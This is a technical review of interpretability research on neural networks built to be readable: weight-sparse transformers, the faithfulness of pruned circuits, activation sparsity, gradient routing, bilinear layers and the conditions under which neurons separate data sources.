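One can limit the number of connections and let training determine where they go, instead of choosing clusters in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a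 few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they learned a mask that selects which individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream to keep. They replaced the rest with their averages and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. At any given loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged its performance on the task.

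The circuit for closing quotes has 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could find such a circuit without starting from a task.

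Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten tokens, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The full network did this, and a correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than its size. Dense models of similar ability made the same error.

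For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but takes more compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that the fastest units on current chips multiply dense blocks of numbers, and they run about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights. Training also keeps gradients for every weight, including the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights would need gradients for ten billion weights.

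Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 review. The larger circuits also separate concepts less cleanly, with some concepts still spread over several units that have other functions too.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with simple stories instead of code. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

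Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that the model could not have. The task was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about ten units. The search evidently combined the model's units into a new ability, as masks can do even in networks with random weights.

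The circuits for real tasks had similar problems. The original model chose a pronoun using an attention head that attended to the earlier name. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because its remaining units were almost inactive except on names. Pruning also changed what some units represented.

In another test, the pronoun had to match the first of two names. The names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it must have used the first name.

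Normalisation contributes to the problem because it amplifies the few units that remain after pruning. When Drori fixed the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, circuits of the same accuracy became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one. Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. A commenter on the post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen sets of units, as parameter decomposition does. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method, the 16-fold figure describes the smallest circuits that can do a task, which may differ from the ones the model uses.

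In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight at a time instead of pruning for a task. A language model writes a rule for where the weight matters, such as before verbs of speech. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and the increase shrinks to 0.002 with the weight restored where the rule applies and to 0.009 with it restored elsewhere, the recoveries are 80% and 10%. This weight passes, because the cutoffs are 75% and 25%.

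Drori trained a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and text, which makes them the fairest comparison. On fresh text, 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. The figure was 15% for one of Gao and colleagues' models and 0.4% for Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to interpret, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

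Pruning an existing model would take much less compute than sparse training, but it may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer and found that its weights became more modular. The circuit for each class contained fewer weights but no fewer units, and the circuits shared as many units as before. At other levels of analysis, fine-tuning the model without pruning changed the results about as much as pruning did. Studies of sparse models therefore need a dense control with the same additional training.

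### Sparse neurons, chosen experts and routed gradients

Developers can also keep the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block. Only the eight most active neurons in each block pass on their output for a given token, so each neuron has to serve a narrow purpose. A language model's descriptions of single neurons predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% in a dense model with the same prediction loss. A dense model of the same width reached 66.7%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity.

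The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as the dense one it matches. Across the 35 models they trained, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with

loss ≈ 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015)

*M* is the number of neurons relative to the width of the residual stream, and *K* is the number of active neurons. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the block about 2.3 times wider compensates for that. It is unknown whether this holds for large models.

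Small circuits were enough to reproduce the model's predictions here too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of the original probability of "eat", and removing them left 20%. A median of 12 neurons was enough on 15 further prompts. These tests set all other neurons to zero, so they may have produced the same kind of false circuit that Drori found.

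The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model may each end up with several functions. MONET, a 2024 design, aims for experts with one function each. According to Golechha and colleagues, its experts learn during training which inputs to handle, without a person assigning them tasks. The router is meant to divide the tasks sensibly among the experts, but a researcher would have to ablate experts to confirm that it does.

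With gradient routing, the developer decides instead. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each weight's update by a mask that depends on the training example:

change in *w*ᵢ = −(learning rate) · *m*ᵢ(*x*) · ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

For example, when the text is about chemistry, *m* could be 1 only for a chosen group of neurons. Those neurons then learn the chemistry, and the developer can delete them later to remove the ability. Someone has to label the training data, and the rest of the network will still learn from any chemistry in unlabelled text. The mask restricts which neurons learn from an example, but all the neurons still run together. Others may therefore come to depend on the chosen group, and deleting it could harm unrelated abilities.

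### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers make interactions between parts easier to calculate. In place of the usual nonlinear function on each neuron, they multiply two linear readings of the input, so every output is a sum of products of two inputs:

*y* = *x*ᵀ*Bx*

*B* is a table of fixed coefficients that one can compute from the weights. If two parts contribute *a* and *b* to the input, then with a symmetric *B*

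*y* = *a*ᵀ*Ba* + *b*ᵀ*Bb* + 2*a*ᵀ*Bb*

The last term is the whole interaction between the parts. If *y* is the square of its input and the parts contribute 2 and −3, the output is 4 + 9 − 12 = 1. With a ReLU neuron, the interaction depends on whether the total is above zero, so a researcher has to know the inputs to calculate it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention recent work that uses this property to extract circuits directly from the weights.

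A symmetric *B* also splits into directions that contribute independently. For *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, the result is

*x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

These two parts reproduce the output exactly, but each mixes both inputs, so the mathematically natural parts may not match human concepts. Stacking layers makes the algebra harder, because two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and ten can multiply 1,024. In a transformer, attention and normalization would still couple the parts.

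### When networks separate by themselves

A network may separate without any of these measures if its training data are suitable. Suppose a layer with non-negative activations has to represent two sources (quantities that vary in the data, such as an object's size and brightness). A linear readout has to recover both sources, and training penalises large weights and high average squared activity. Theoretical work on efficient representations gives an exact condition for when the best layer uses separate neurons for each source.

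Let both sources average zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents one source has to add 1 to it to avoid negative values. The alternative is a pair of mixed neurons that represent (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, again with a constant added to each. Both layers have equally large weights and the same activity apart from the constants, so the squared constants decide which is better:

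| Combinations in the data | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations of extreme values occur | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| The sizes of the two sources never add up to more than 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

In the first case, the sum of the sources can fall to −2, so mixed neurons need large constants and separate neurons are better. In the second, one source is always zero when the other is extreme, so mixed neurons need smaller constants and mixing is better.

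For any number of sources, the best layer separates them if every possible mixed neuron, with weights *w*, satisfies

(min *w*·*s*)² + Σ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ cov(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₖ) > Σ *w*ⱼ² (min *s*ⱼ)²

The minimum is over the data, and the first sum is over all ordered pairs of different sources. Each source has mean zero, with its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The left side is the penalty for the mixed neuron and the right side is the penalty for separate neurons, leaving out the variances common to both.

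Which combinations of source values occur matters more than how correlated the sources are. If all four combinations of the two sources' extreme values occur, even rarely, separate neurons are best at any correlation short of perfect. In the second row of the table, mixing them is still best even if the sources are completely uncorrelated. A developer who wants separate neurons for size and brightness might therefore add pictures of large dark objects and small bright ones to the training data. In a transformer, the condition is at most a rough guide, because the residual stream can hold negative values.

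Training might also favor networks with few connections between modules because they are more degenerate, meaning that more changes to their weights leave the loss the same. Suppose two weights *u* and *v* form a path of strength *uv* between two modules. If the task needs a strength of 0.5, only about 0.7% of weight pairs between −1 and 1 come within 0.01 of it. If the task needs no connection, 5.6% of pairs come within 0.01 of zero, because either weight can be large if the other is small. Solutions with unused paths between modules therefore take up more of the space of possible weights, and a random search would find them more often. A similar preference for degenerate solutions has been proven for Bayesian learning in singular learning theory, but it is less certain that gradient descent shares it. Ordinary networks have low scores, so any such preference is probably weak, or most tasks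 need the connections.

Degeneracy can also hide modules. Suppose two modules each pass on one number through a linear layer, so the weight matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *C* is 1. If we rotate the layer's outputs by 45 degrees and reverse the rotation in the next layer, the network still computes the same function, but all four weights now have the same magnitude and *C* falls to 0.5, the chance level. A low score for an ordinary network may therefore mean only that its modules don't line up with its neurons.

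### Readable networks and the ones in use

A common objection is that a network trained to be readable reveals little about the networks people use. The objection is serious because Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. It doesn't matter to a developer who can deploy the readable network itself, for example in a narrow task where a small model is good enough.

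Sparse and dense versions of a model seem to use partly different mechanisms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after this training, compared with about 7% expected by chance for a top ten out of 144 heads. Someone who studied only the sparse version would still get about half of the original's important heads wrong.

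Some evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense ones, and both kinds of model do poorly on much the same tokens. Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds directly by training a sparse model together with bridges. These are simple maps, placed before every attention and MLP block, that translate the sparse model's activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They trained the sparse model and bridges to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

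They then changed one unit in the sparse model and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model. When they changed the unit for the type of quote, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat the end of a "return True" line as the end of a "while True" line, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model show that the bridge can carry a useful direction across, but not that the dense model computes that direction in the same way as the sparse one.

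Readable networks are more clearly useful for testing methods, because researchers know which parts the method should find. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer of their sparse model and compared the results with the layer's real neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. They also trained a dense block to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Repeating the comparison on that dense block would better match the problem researchers face in ordinary networks, and they could still check the results against the original sparse neurons.
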